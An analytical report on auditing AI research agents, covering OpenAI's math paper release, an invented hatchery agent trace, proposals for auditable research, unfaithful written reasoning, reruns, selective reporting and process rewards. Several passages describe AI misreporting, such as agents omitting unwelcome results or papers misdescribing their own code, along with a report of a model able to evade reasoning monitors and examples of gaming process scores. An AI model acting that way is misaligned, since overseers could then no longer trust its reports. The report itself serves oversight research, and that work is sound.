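The Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) that 127 of the solved problems came with checked code at release. In its description of the collection, OpenAI says that about 42% of the main results have Lean versions. To check the rest, a mathematician has to follow the argument, which in many papers runs to over 100 pages.

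The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If the audit found it, OpenAI could have finished the audit before publishing. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks the company should have announced the verified results first.

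At the end of November, Infobae was still reporting only three withdrawals. thezvi argues that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake, so the model's own checking must be fairly good. This is some evidence, but how much depends on how many of the manuscripts anyone has read closely. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. He expects acceptance to take time. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

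The chance that one of these manuscripts is wrong depends partly on how many other problems the model attempted. Suppose a model correctly solves 300 problems and writes a convincing but false proof for 2% of the problems it can't solve. If it attempted 400 problems in total, it would produce two false proofs, and fewer than 1% of its manuscripts would be wrong. If it attempted 4,000, it would produce 74, and about a fifth would be wrong. A reader can't tell from a single unchecked manuscript how many problems the model attempted.

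OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, but it didn't disclose which ones the model failed to solve. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published the results it judged significant enough. Readers therefore can't calculate how often the model claimed a proof it didn't have. thezvi quotes a prompt that told the model it was meant to resolve the problem and present a full solution, even if the problem was open. Such an instruction might encourage persistence, but it might also encourage a false proof. Similarly, the agents in the shadow evaluations had to produce a paper whatever they found.

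### What else people want to know

Even when Lean has checked a proof of exactly the right statement, the check doesn't show how the proof was found. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and whether that is true matters for predicting what the model will do on the next problem. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, says to treat such claims as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

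The source of an idea can also be in dispute, and a correct proof does not settle the question. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof for each result. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had initially said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. The Navier–Stokes result led to a more serious dispute. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

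The objection also fails for the problems that the model didn't solve. A mathematician choosing what to work on can infer little about a problem's difficulty from the agent's failure unless she knows how long it tried, which approaches it ruled out, and whether it gave each a fair test. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems, but even a complete list wouldn't give the mathematician this information. Nguyen similarly needed to know how well the detector agent had searched before he could say how much to conclude from its failure.

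## Auditing an AI agent's inquiry, and where human standards do not carry over

Judging a search like the detector agent's requires an audit that compares the record of what the agent did with a standard for how it should have investigated. Kirgis and colleagues had already argued in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) that evaluators need this kind of work. They say that even a properly built benchmark wouldn't make it unnecessary, because on long tasks agents find shortcuts that a rigorous designer can't foresee. In reply to the objection that large-scale log analysis has the same limitations as the evaluations it checks, they say they expect it only to provide valuable information at a reasonable cost, not to solve evaluation. Luo and colleagues' results fit this modest claim, since their automated auditor caught more faults when it had the logs and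 code than when it had only the paper.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends that an auditor first decide what she wants to learn. If a search tool broke halfway through, that is her main finding when she is checking whether an evaluation worked as intended, but to judge how the agent inquired, she needs to know what it did next. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, separates producing and organizing logs from mining them for failures and abnormal behaviour. Mining can't recover what the scaffold never recorded, so an auditor judging an inquiry needs a record of the client's question, everything the agent could see at each step, its credences before and after each result, its failed attempts, and the resources it had left. To avoid outcome bias, she should reach her verdict before she learns whether the answer was right.

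Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, warn that the recorded reasoning and tool calls of a complex agent are usually too long for people to review. They suggest validating the agent's tools separately. Developers could test an image-analysis model or a database query in advance, as a laboratory tests an analyser against reference standards, and then not recheck it at every use. An auditor should spend her time on the agent's decisions about which tool to use and what to give it, because each research question is different and nobody can validate those decisions in advance.

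### An invented run in ten steps

In this invented example, the owner of the hatchery asks a research agent to find out why trout at his second site have been growing slowly since March.

| Step | What the agent did | What came back, or what it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed explanations | New feed 0.50, cold water 0.30, crowding 0.20 |
| 2 | Opened the growth records | Growth fell in March, when the owner changed the feed. Feed 0.70, cold water 0.18, crowding 0.12 |
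| 3 | Searched for papers on feed and slow growth, and opened 3 of 40 | All three blame feed |
| 4 | Requested the water temperature log | Error: file not found |
| 5 | Revised its credences | "Temperature was probably normal." Feed 0.83, cold water 0.05, crowding 0.12 |
| 6 | Compared 12 tanks on the new feed with 6 still on the old | No clear difference |
| 7 | Repeated the comparison without two tanks it called outliers | Significantly slower growth on the new feed |
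| 8 | Ordered a laboratory analysis of the feed | Protein 10% below the label |
| 9 | Revised its credences | Feed 0.95, cold water 0.02, crowding 0.03 |
| 10 | Submitted its report | "The new feed is the cause", citing the growth records, the papers, the second comparison and the laboratory |

An auditor can answer some questions about this run from the trace, but not others.

| | Question | Can the trace answer it? |
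|---|---|---|
| Search | Did the agent look for evidence of a rival cause? | Yes. It asked for the temperature log once and never looked into crowding |
| Search | Did it open those three papers because it expected them to agree? | No. The trace lists what it opened, but not why |
| Revision | Did a result justify each change of credence? | In part. The auditor also has to judge how strong each result was |
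| Revision | Did it exclude two tanks because it disliked the first comparison? | In part. The order is visible, but the motive is not |
| Stopping | Did it stop with resources left? | Yes, if the scaffold logs the remaining budget |
| Stopping | Was another test worth running? | In part. The auditor needs the cost of the test and of a wrong answer |
| Reporting | Did it leave out anything relevant? | Yes. The report omits the missing log and the first comparison |
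| Reporting | Was this the only run? | No |

The auditor can check some of the revisions with arithmetic. When the agent read the growth records, its odds on the feed rose from 1 to about 2.3, so it must have treated a fall in March as 2.3 times as likely if the feed was to blame. The agent didn't record this figure, but the auditor can calculate it and ask a fish biologist whether it is reasonable, given that water can also be cold in March. After the temperature log failed to open, the agent cut its odds on cold water by a factor of about four. The auditor can reject that revision without a biologist, because a file is no less likely to fail to open when the water is cold.

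The two excluded tanks are harder to judge. There are 153 ways to exclude two of the 18 tanks, and someone who chooses among them after seeing the data has a good chance of producing a significant difference. But if the pumps in those two tanks had failed, a careful scientist would also have excluded the tanks, and she might have noticed the fault only because the first comparison looked odd.

### What four proposals would catch

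In 2026, several groups proposed ways to make such audits easier. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose the Auditable Autonomous Research standard. Gritta, Paul and colleagues, in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, score an agent's compliance with a checklist. Yu, Feng and colleagues, in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, built EpiCompass, a scaffold that audits an inquiry while it is under way.

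| Proposal | What it records | Who does the checking | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol | Each hypothesis, its credence, the evidence behind every change, and its verdict | The agent, within limits that the scaffold enforces | Three runs against three by a planning agent, plus runs on other tasks and models |
| Auditable Autonomous Research | Links from each claim in the report to its sources | Automated tests of support, and expert readers | A worked example only |
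| Compliance score | The whole trace | A language model with a checklist that people wrote | 20 tasks, three agents |
| EpiCompass | A tree of hypotheses, with credences and the experiments for and against each | The agent's own model, with help from replayed experiments | Three benchmarks, three models |

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol would have made it harder for the agent to lower its credence in the cold-water hypothesis, because the agent must attach evidence to every change. If the evidence is a calculation or an analysis, the agent must also certify that the result is trustworthy. It can call a hypothesis "supported" only at a credence of 0.8 or more, and "refuted" only at 0.2 or less. The registry keeps every entry and chains it to the one before, so the agent can't quietly rewrite its history. But the agent certifies its own evidence, so a careless agent could have attached and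 certified its remark about normal temperatures. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* acknowledges this weakness and suggests programmed checks or an independent auditor agent.

In the test, agents using the protocol usually updated a credence after attaching evidence. The planning agents recorded no updates, but they had no tool for recording them, which weakens the comparison. The researchers don't report whether the protocol led to better explanations. This kind of audit also depends on the agent recording which results bear on which hypotheses. In one run with GPT-4.1, an older model, the agent proposed three hypotheses and carried out calculations but never attached any result to a hypothesis.

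The registry does make some new checks possible. Agents often merged several hypotheses into one and gave the result an average starting credence of 0.81. That is already above the threshold for "supported", so the threshold alone gives the agent no reason to test the merged hypothesis harder. If a merged hypothesis keeps all the claims of the hypotheses it combines, it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. An auditor could look for violations of this rule without knowing any materials science, although she would have to check that the merger had not weakened the original claims.

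Rasheed and colleagues start from the finished report. They call an agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them, using only the report, its sources and a graph that links the two. They propose four measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to sources |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations in which the source really supports the claim |
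| Contradiction transparency | Share of the conflicts between sources that the report discloses |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

In the worked example, two agents read the same four papers on whether language models answer more accurately when they can look things up. One agent makes three sweeping claims. Only one claim has a traceable source (a score of 0.33), one citation in four is sound (0.25), and the agent discloses neither of two conflicts (0). The other agent limits its claims to particular sizes of model and kinds of question, and scores 1 on all three measures. The number of conflicts falls from two for the first agent to one for the second, although the papers are the same. The example seems to count papers that conflict with the agent's claims, whereas the definition counts papers that conflict with each other, so anyone who adopts the standard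 will have to choose between the two counts.

These measures suit a literature review better than they suit the invented run. Crowding never appears in the agent's report, so there is no claim about it to trace. The three papers agree, so there is no conflict to disclose. An agent can also always reduce the number of conflicts it finds by reading less.

Gritta and colleagues have a language model answer a list of yes-or-no questions about an agent's whole trace. One of their tasks asks for the total points scored by Formula 1 drivers over 28 in a certain race. Its checklist has twelve questions, such as whether the agent looked up the race calendar and whether it used code to add up the points. GPT-4.1 answered correctly but added the points without code, and scored 84 out of 100. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini picked the wrong drivers and so got the wrong answer, but scored 97. Gritta and colleagues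 had given heavy weights to the use of tools, so adding correctly without a tool lost far more points than picking the wrong drivers. They say experts in each field should set their own weights.

When GPT-4.1 was the judge, its verdicts agreed with human ones at least 95% of the time. It is less clear whether the verdicts measure good inquiry. On 15 public tasks, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 70 points and o3-mini only 44, although o3-mini got six answers right and GPT-4.1-mini got five. Gritta and colleagues hope that process evaluation will remain useful where nobody knows the answer, but only someone who has already solved the problem could write several of the questions on the Formula 1 checklist, such as whether the agent found a particular race or particular drivers. Similarly, the hatchery owner could write a question about whether the agent obtained the temperature log, but couldn't write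 one about whether it identified the faulty pump without already knowing that the pump was at fault.

The EpiCompass scaffold would have shown the agent its own first comparison. It labels each experiment as supporting, conflicting with or neutral towards each hypothesis. When the agent tries to submit an answer, EpiCompass shows it the whole tree, and the agent can revise, run more experiments or confirm. On a benchmark of altered physical laws, EpiCompass raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's success rate from 46.6% to 60.9%. A simpler scaffold that also sampled four hypotheses at a time but kept no tree reached 49.9%, so having more hypotheses doesn't explain most of the gain.

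Yu and colleagues also classified the mistakes in 243 runs. The share in which an agent recognized conflicting evidence but kept its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%, while the share in which it explored too narrowly fell only from 16.9% to 14.8%. In this case, a change in how agents kept track of evidence came with more right answers, a link that Bansal and Balaji and Shi and colleagues have not shown for their process scores. However, hypotheses on these benchmarks are programs that the scaffold can replay against every past experiment. For a claim that is not a program, such as "crowding slows growth", someone would have to judge each label.

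### Written reasoning that may not be the reason

An agent that can't alter its log can't hide that it ran a comparison. But the reasoning it writes may not reflect what determines its choices.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence for and against the faithfulness of models' written reasoning. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models given a hint in the prompt often gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that a model may continue writing reasoning long after it has settled on its answer. But two 2025 studies, one by Emmons and colleagues and one by Sydney Von Arx, found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot do the task without it.

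So an auditor has more reason to trust a long calculation that the agent could not have done in one go than to trust a passing remark. A remark such as "Temperature was probably normal" may have led the agent to lower its credence, or the agent may have written it after already making its decision. Most of the tests also concern a whole model or a whole response, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* points out, while an auditor usually wants to know whether one particular step mattered.

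Newer models may make this harder. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how far the model's written reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI concludes in its September 2026 safety overview that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company has seen no sign of Astra concealing its reasoning within ordinary text, and says the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. These findings don't show that Astra disguises its reasons unprompted, but they count against auditing an agent by its written reasoning alone.

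Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this alarmed them, mainly because they feared other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

The same doubt applies to an agent's stated credences. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol records the number the model gives when prompted, but nobody knows how closely that number matches whatever guides the model's next action. An auditor can be more confident about what the agent did or didn't do, for example that it never requested data on crowding, whatever its reasons were.

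### Running the inquiry again

Under Pritchard's idea of luck, Daniel's method could be judged by imagining it at a hundred other hatcheries. With a research agent, an auditor can actually run that test. She can also run a controlled experiment on a single decision. If she suspects that the agent excluded two tanks because of an unwelcome result, she could restore the agent to its state before the first comparison and rerun it 40 times. In 20 reruns she would give it the original result, and in the other 20 a clear difference supporting her suspicion about the feed. If the agent excluded the tanks in 14 of the first 20 reruns and only 2 of the second 20, she would have strong evidence that unwelcome results prompt the exclusions.

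This would show what the agent tends to do from that point, which is not quite the same as showing why it did so originally. Rasheed and colleagues add that the model may make different choices when someone repeats the run, and that ordinary logs don't record what led to the original choices. The auditor also can't return the hatchery to its earlier state. She can give a rerun agent the laboratory's original report on the feed, but if it asks for a gill sample that nobody took, she can't supply one. The developer may also have withdrawn the model by the time she starts work.

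We can't rerun Daniel, so we judge him partly by his character and his own account of his reasons. With an AI agent, an auditor can often replace both with a measure of how frequently the agent behaves a certain way across repeated runs. This is an improvement if she can run the agent enough times.

### Many runs and one report

Suppose an agent blames the feed in 30% of its runs and something else in the rest. A rival of the feed company who launches ten independent runs has a 97% chance of getting at least one report that blames the feed, and can send the owner only that report. Every step in the report's trace may be sound, so an auditor who reads only that trace can't find the fault, which is in how the report was selected.

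The head of a laboratory could do something similar with ten students, but it would take months, and the nine others would remember what they had found. Copies of an agent finish in an afternoon, and somebody can delete their logs. An auditor therefore needs a list of every run on the question, preferably from the company that hosts the model rather than the person who chose the report. As with registered reports, the owner could also ask that the number of runs and the rule for combining them be stated in advance.

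The results of Yu and colleagues show how much extra attempts can matter. On a benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, a plain agent using Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 6.1% of problems with one attempt and 18.2% when any of three attempts could count. EpiCompass solved 15.2% with one attempt and 36.4% with three. Comparing the plain agent's best of three with a single run of EpiCompass would therefore make keeping track of the evidence look useless. On the benchmark, successful attempts could be identified by checking them against the hidden laws. The hatchery owner would have no such check and might simply choose the most confident report.

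Running many copies is a good idea if the owner sees all the results. Learning that three of the ten copies blamed the feed would make him properly cautious. But the copies are not independent, because they share the same training. They may all make the same mistake, just as Ruth's testing kit can repeat an error on the same water.

### An inquirer whose memory is its context

Apart from what it learned in training, an agent may remember only its context, the text the model can take in at once. On a long task, the context may fill up, and the scaffold then has to drop or summarize earlier parts. Even material that remains may lose its influence as the context grows.

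Rasheed and colleagues describe two failures of The AI Scientist that they attribute to this. In one, the plan was to test several settings of a validation procedure. By the time the system had finished debugging, its code tested only one, but its paper described them all. In the other, the aim was to train a model with less computing. The new method was more accurate but took 23% more operations and 18% more time, yet the paper presented it as an improvement in efficiency. Rasheed and colleagues recommend storing such requirements in a permanent structure outside the context, where software can compare them with the code and the results.

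The dispute over time-slice rationality is less abstract for an agent like this. When a scaffold has just cleared an agent's context, Hedden's comparison of an old notebook to a colleague's note is almost literally true. After the second comparison of tanks, for example, the scaffold might replace the earlier text with a summary that mentions only the slower growth on the new feed. The agent that writes the report would have no trace of the first comparison, and by Hedden's standard its confidence may fit all the evidence it has.

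The owner would still have a legitimate complaint, because he paid for a comparison that found nothing and never heard about it. The lost result is still in the log, and the scaffold could easily have retrieved it. So the auditor should assess the whole system, including the model, the scaffold and the stored record. She may find that the model reasoned sensibly from a bad summary it received from another part of the system.

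Puzzles about personal identity also become easier to handle. If someone restores a saved run and lets two copies continue, the copies resemble Hedden's Lefty and Righty, who both step out of the teletransporter. An auditor can require each copy's report to account for everything in the record they share, without deciding which copy is the original agent. This makes consistency over time a requirement on the inquiry the owner commissioned, and leaves open whether it is also a requirement on a thinker.

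### When reading is cheap

Under Weitzman's rule, the best order for the steps of an inquiry depends partly on how long each step takes the inquirer. Suppose that a review of the literature has a 10% chance of settling what is wrong with the trout, and a trial with clean tanks has a 50% chance. Ruth would need 40 hours for the review and 8 for the trial. The trial gives her 25 times the chance of success per hour, so she should start with it. An AI agent might finish the review in six minutes, but its trial would still take 8 hours because the fish would not grow or die any faster, so the agent should start with the review. An auditor who applied a standard written for human investigators would wrongly mark the agent down for this.

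Some excuses that work for people fail for agents. Ruth could reasonably open only 3 of 40 papers because reading the rest would take a week. The invented agent could have read them all for very little money, so it needs another justification for opening only three.

The people who receive the report don't read any faster than before. Lotz and Wenzel remark that someone who gets 10 to 50 references after ten minutes of automated searching has saved only the work of preselecting them. They also cite evidence that, for current models with web search, a quarter to a half of citations name a real source that doesn't support the claim. At five minutes each, checking 40 citations takes over three hours. If ten of them don't support their claims, a reader who checks five at random has a 78% chance of finding at least one of the ten. She then knows the report has bad citations, but she hasn't found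 most of them.

This suggests that making a report quick to check matters more for agents than it did for people. When a report took longer to write than to check, authors had little need to save their readers time. An agent that can write a report in minutes should do so, for example by quoting the passage that supports each claim.

### Do norms of inquiry bind a machine?

Friedman's instrumental principle applies only to someone who wants to figure something out, and it isn't obvious that a language model does. Peirce thought that a written question was not enough to create real doubt, and a prompt is just a written question. If an agent has neither curiosity nor doubt, perhaps it isn't inquiring at all, and we can only use the norms for inquirers to assess it from outside.

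Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, defends a strong version of this view and explicitly includes norms of inquiry. She compares a courtroom recording with a human witness. Both may produce the same true sentence, but only the witness has an obligation to tell the truth. She holds that norms can govern a system only if it treats some limits as absolute, instead of weighing them against benefits, and can stop when it is about to cross one, not merely because stopping scores higher. She argues that language models trained on human preferences can do neither. Their training compresses every value into a single score, and she holds that everything they do afterwards follows from maximizing it.

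The last step is the most doubtful. Training adjusts a model so that its outputs tend to earn high scores, but the finished model doesn't have to calculate a score when it decides whether to request a temperature log. How it decides depends on what training produced inside the network. Sarma accepts that people use optimization too, and says the difference is that it doesn't determine everything they do. Her proof therefore depends on the claim that a system shaped entirely by optimization can contain nothing but optimization, and a critic can reasonably ask for evidence of that.

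In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) define an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals such as knowledge without continuous human input, and that changes what people can come to know. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether AI systems have justified beliefs, but think the systems' effects are what matter for ethics and safety. Those effects are a good reason to hold agents to standards, but they don't show that agents have a duty to meet those standards, since a polluted river also affects people and has no duties.

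An agent's failure to follow a stated norm does not show that the norm doesn't bind it. The open models that Zhang and colleagues tested followed a stated stopping rule only in part or not at all, which seems to count against the idea that norms can guide these systems. But Kornblith's physicist also ignored what he ought to have done, and nobody concludes that he had no obligation to listen. It would count in favour of a machine's being bound if it corrected itself because it recognized a fault, including when nobody had given it a rule. Traces contain many apparent examples, but the doubts about written reasoning make them hard to interpret.

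An auditor can do most of her work without settling this. On Falbo's view, norms of inquiry are practical and come from goals, and the hatchery owner has a goal whether or not his agent does. He can say the agent investigated badly for his purposes, just as he can say a thermometer is inaccurate. Lotz and Wenzel assign responsibility for a system's results to the researchers who use it and decide how to review those results. If the agent ignored a failed comparison, the appropriate response is to repair or replace it, and to ask why the person in charge sent out its report without checking it.

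Norms about an inquirer's attitudes are harder to transfer. Applying the ignorance norm, for example, requires deciding whether an agent knows anything. As a practical substitute, the owner can check that the agent doesn't spend his money on questions its own record has already settled.

### Rewarding good process in training

Developers can also use standards of inquiry to train agents. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) was an early step in this direction. People labelled the individual steps in a language model's solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the labels. When used to choose among many solutions to the same problem, this second model picked a correct one more often than a model trained only on whether final answers were right. The researchers did not go on to retrain the model that wrote the solutions.

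A developer who rewarded only right answers would have rewarded Daniel as much as Ruth, and an agent trained that way might learn to guess. Open questions may also have no known answer to reward. Rewarding how the agent conducts its research could avoid both problems, but research steps are harder to score than steps in a proof. A proof step is usually right or wrong whatever comes later, while the value of a test depends on its cost, on the rival explanations, and on what the agent will do with the result. Developers would have to know what good research looks like in enough detail to score it, and the agent would learn any mistakes in their scoring as habits. They might also train away an unconventional approach that works.

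A score can also stop measuring what it used to measure once it becomes a target. Suppose half of an agent's runs are sound, and 80% of the sound runs and 20% of the unsound ones include an attempt to refute the favourite explanation. A run with such an attempt then has an 80% chance of being sound. If a developer rewards these attempts until every run has one, and the agent has learned only to add them, that chance falls to 50%, although every run gets full marks.

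An agent could satisfy the measures described in this report without inquiring well. Gritta and colleagues warn that even the best automated judges can miss needless use of tools, so an agent rewarded for compliance might learn to work out a sum itself and then send it to the calculator anyway. An agent that never changed its stated credence would pass the test for drift perfectly. Open-Endedness Bench has safeguards against some of these tactics, but its developers haven't yet tried them on agents that know about the scoring.

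Rewarding reasoning that looks good could be especially harmful, because an agent might learn to write better accounts of its choices without making better choices. Auditors would then lose some of the evidence they now have. It seems safer to reward what an agent does, such as retrieving the missing temperature log, and to keep some checks out of training. Those checks will stay informative only if developers also avoid using them to choose among trained agents, since that selects for high scores too.
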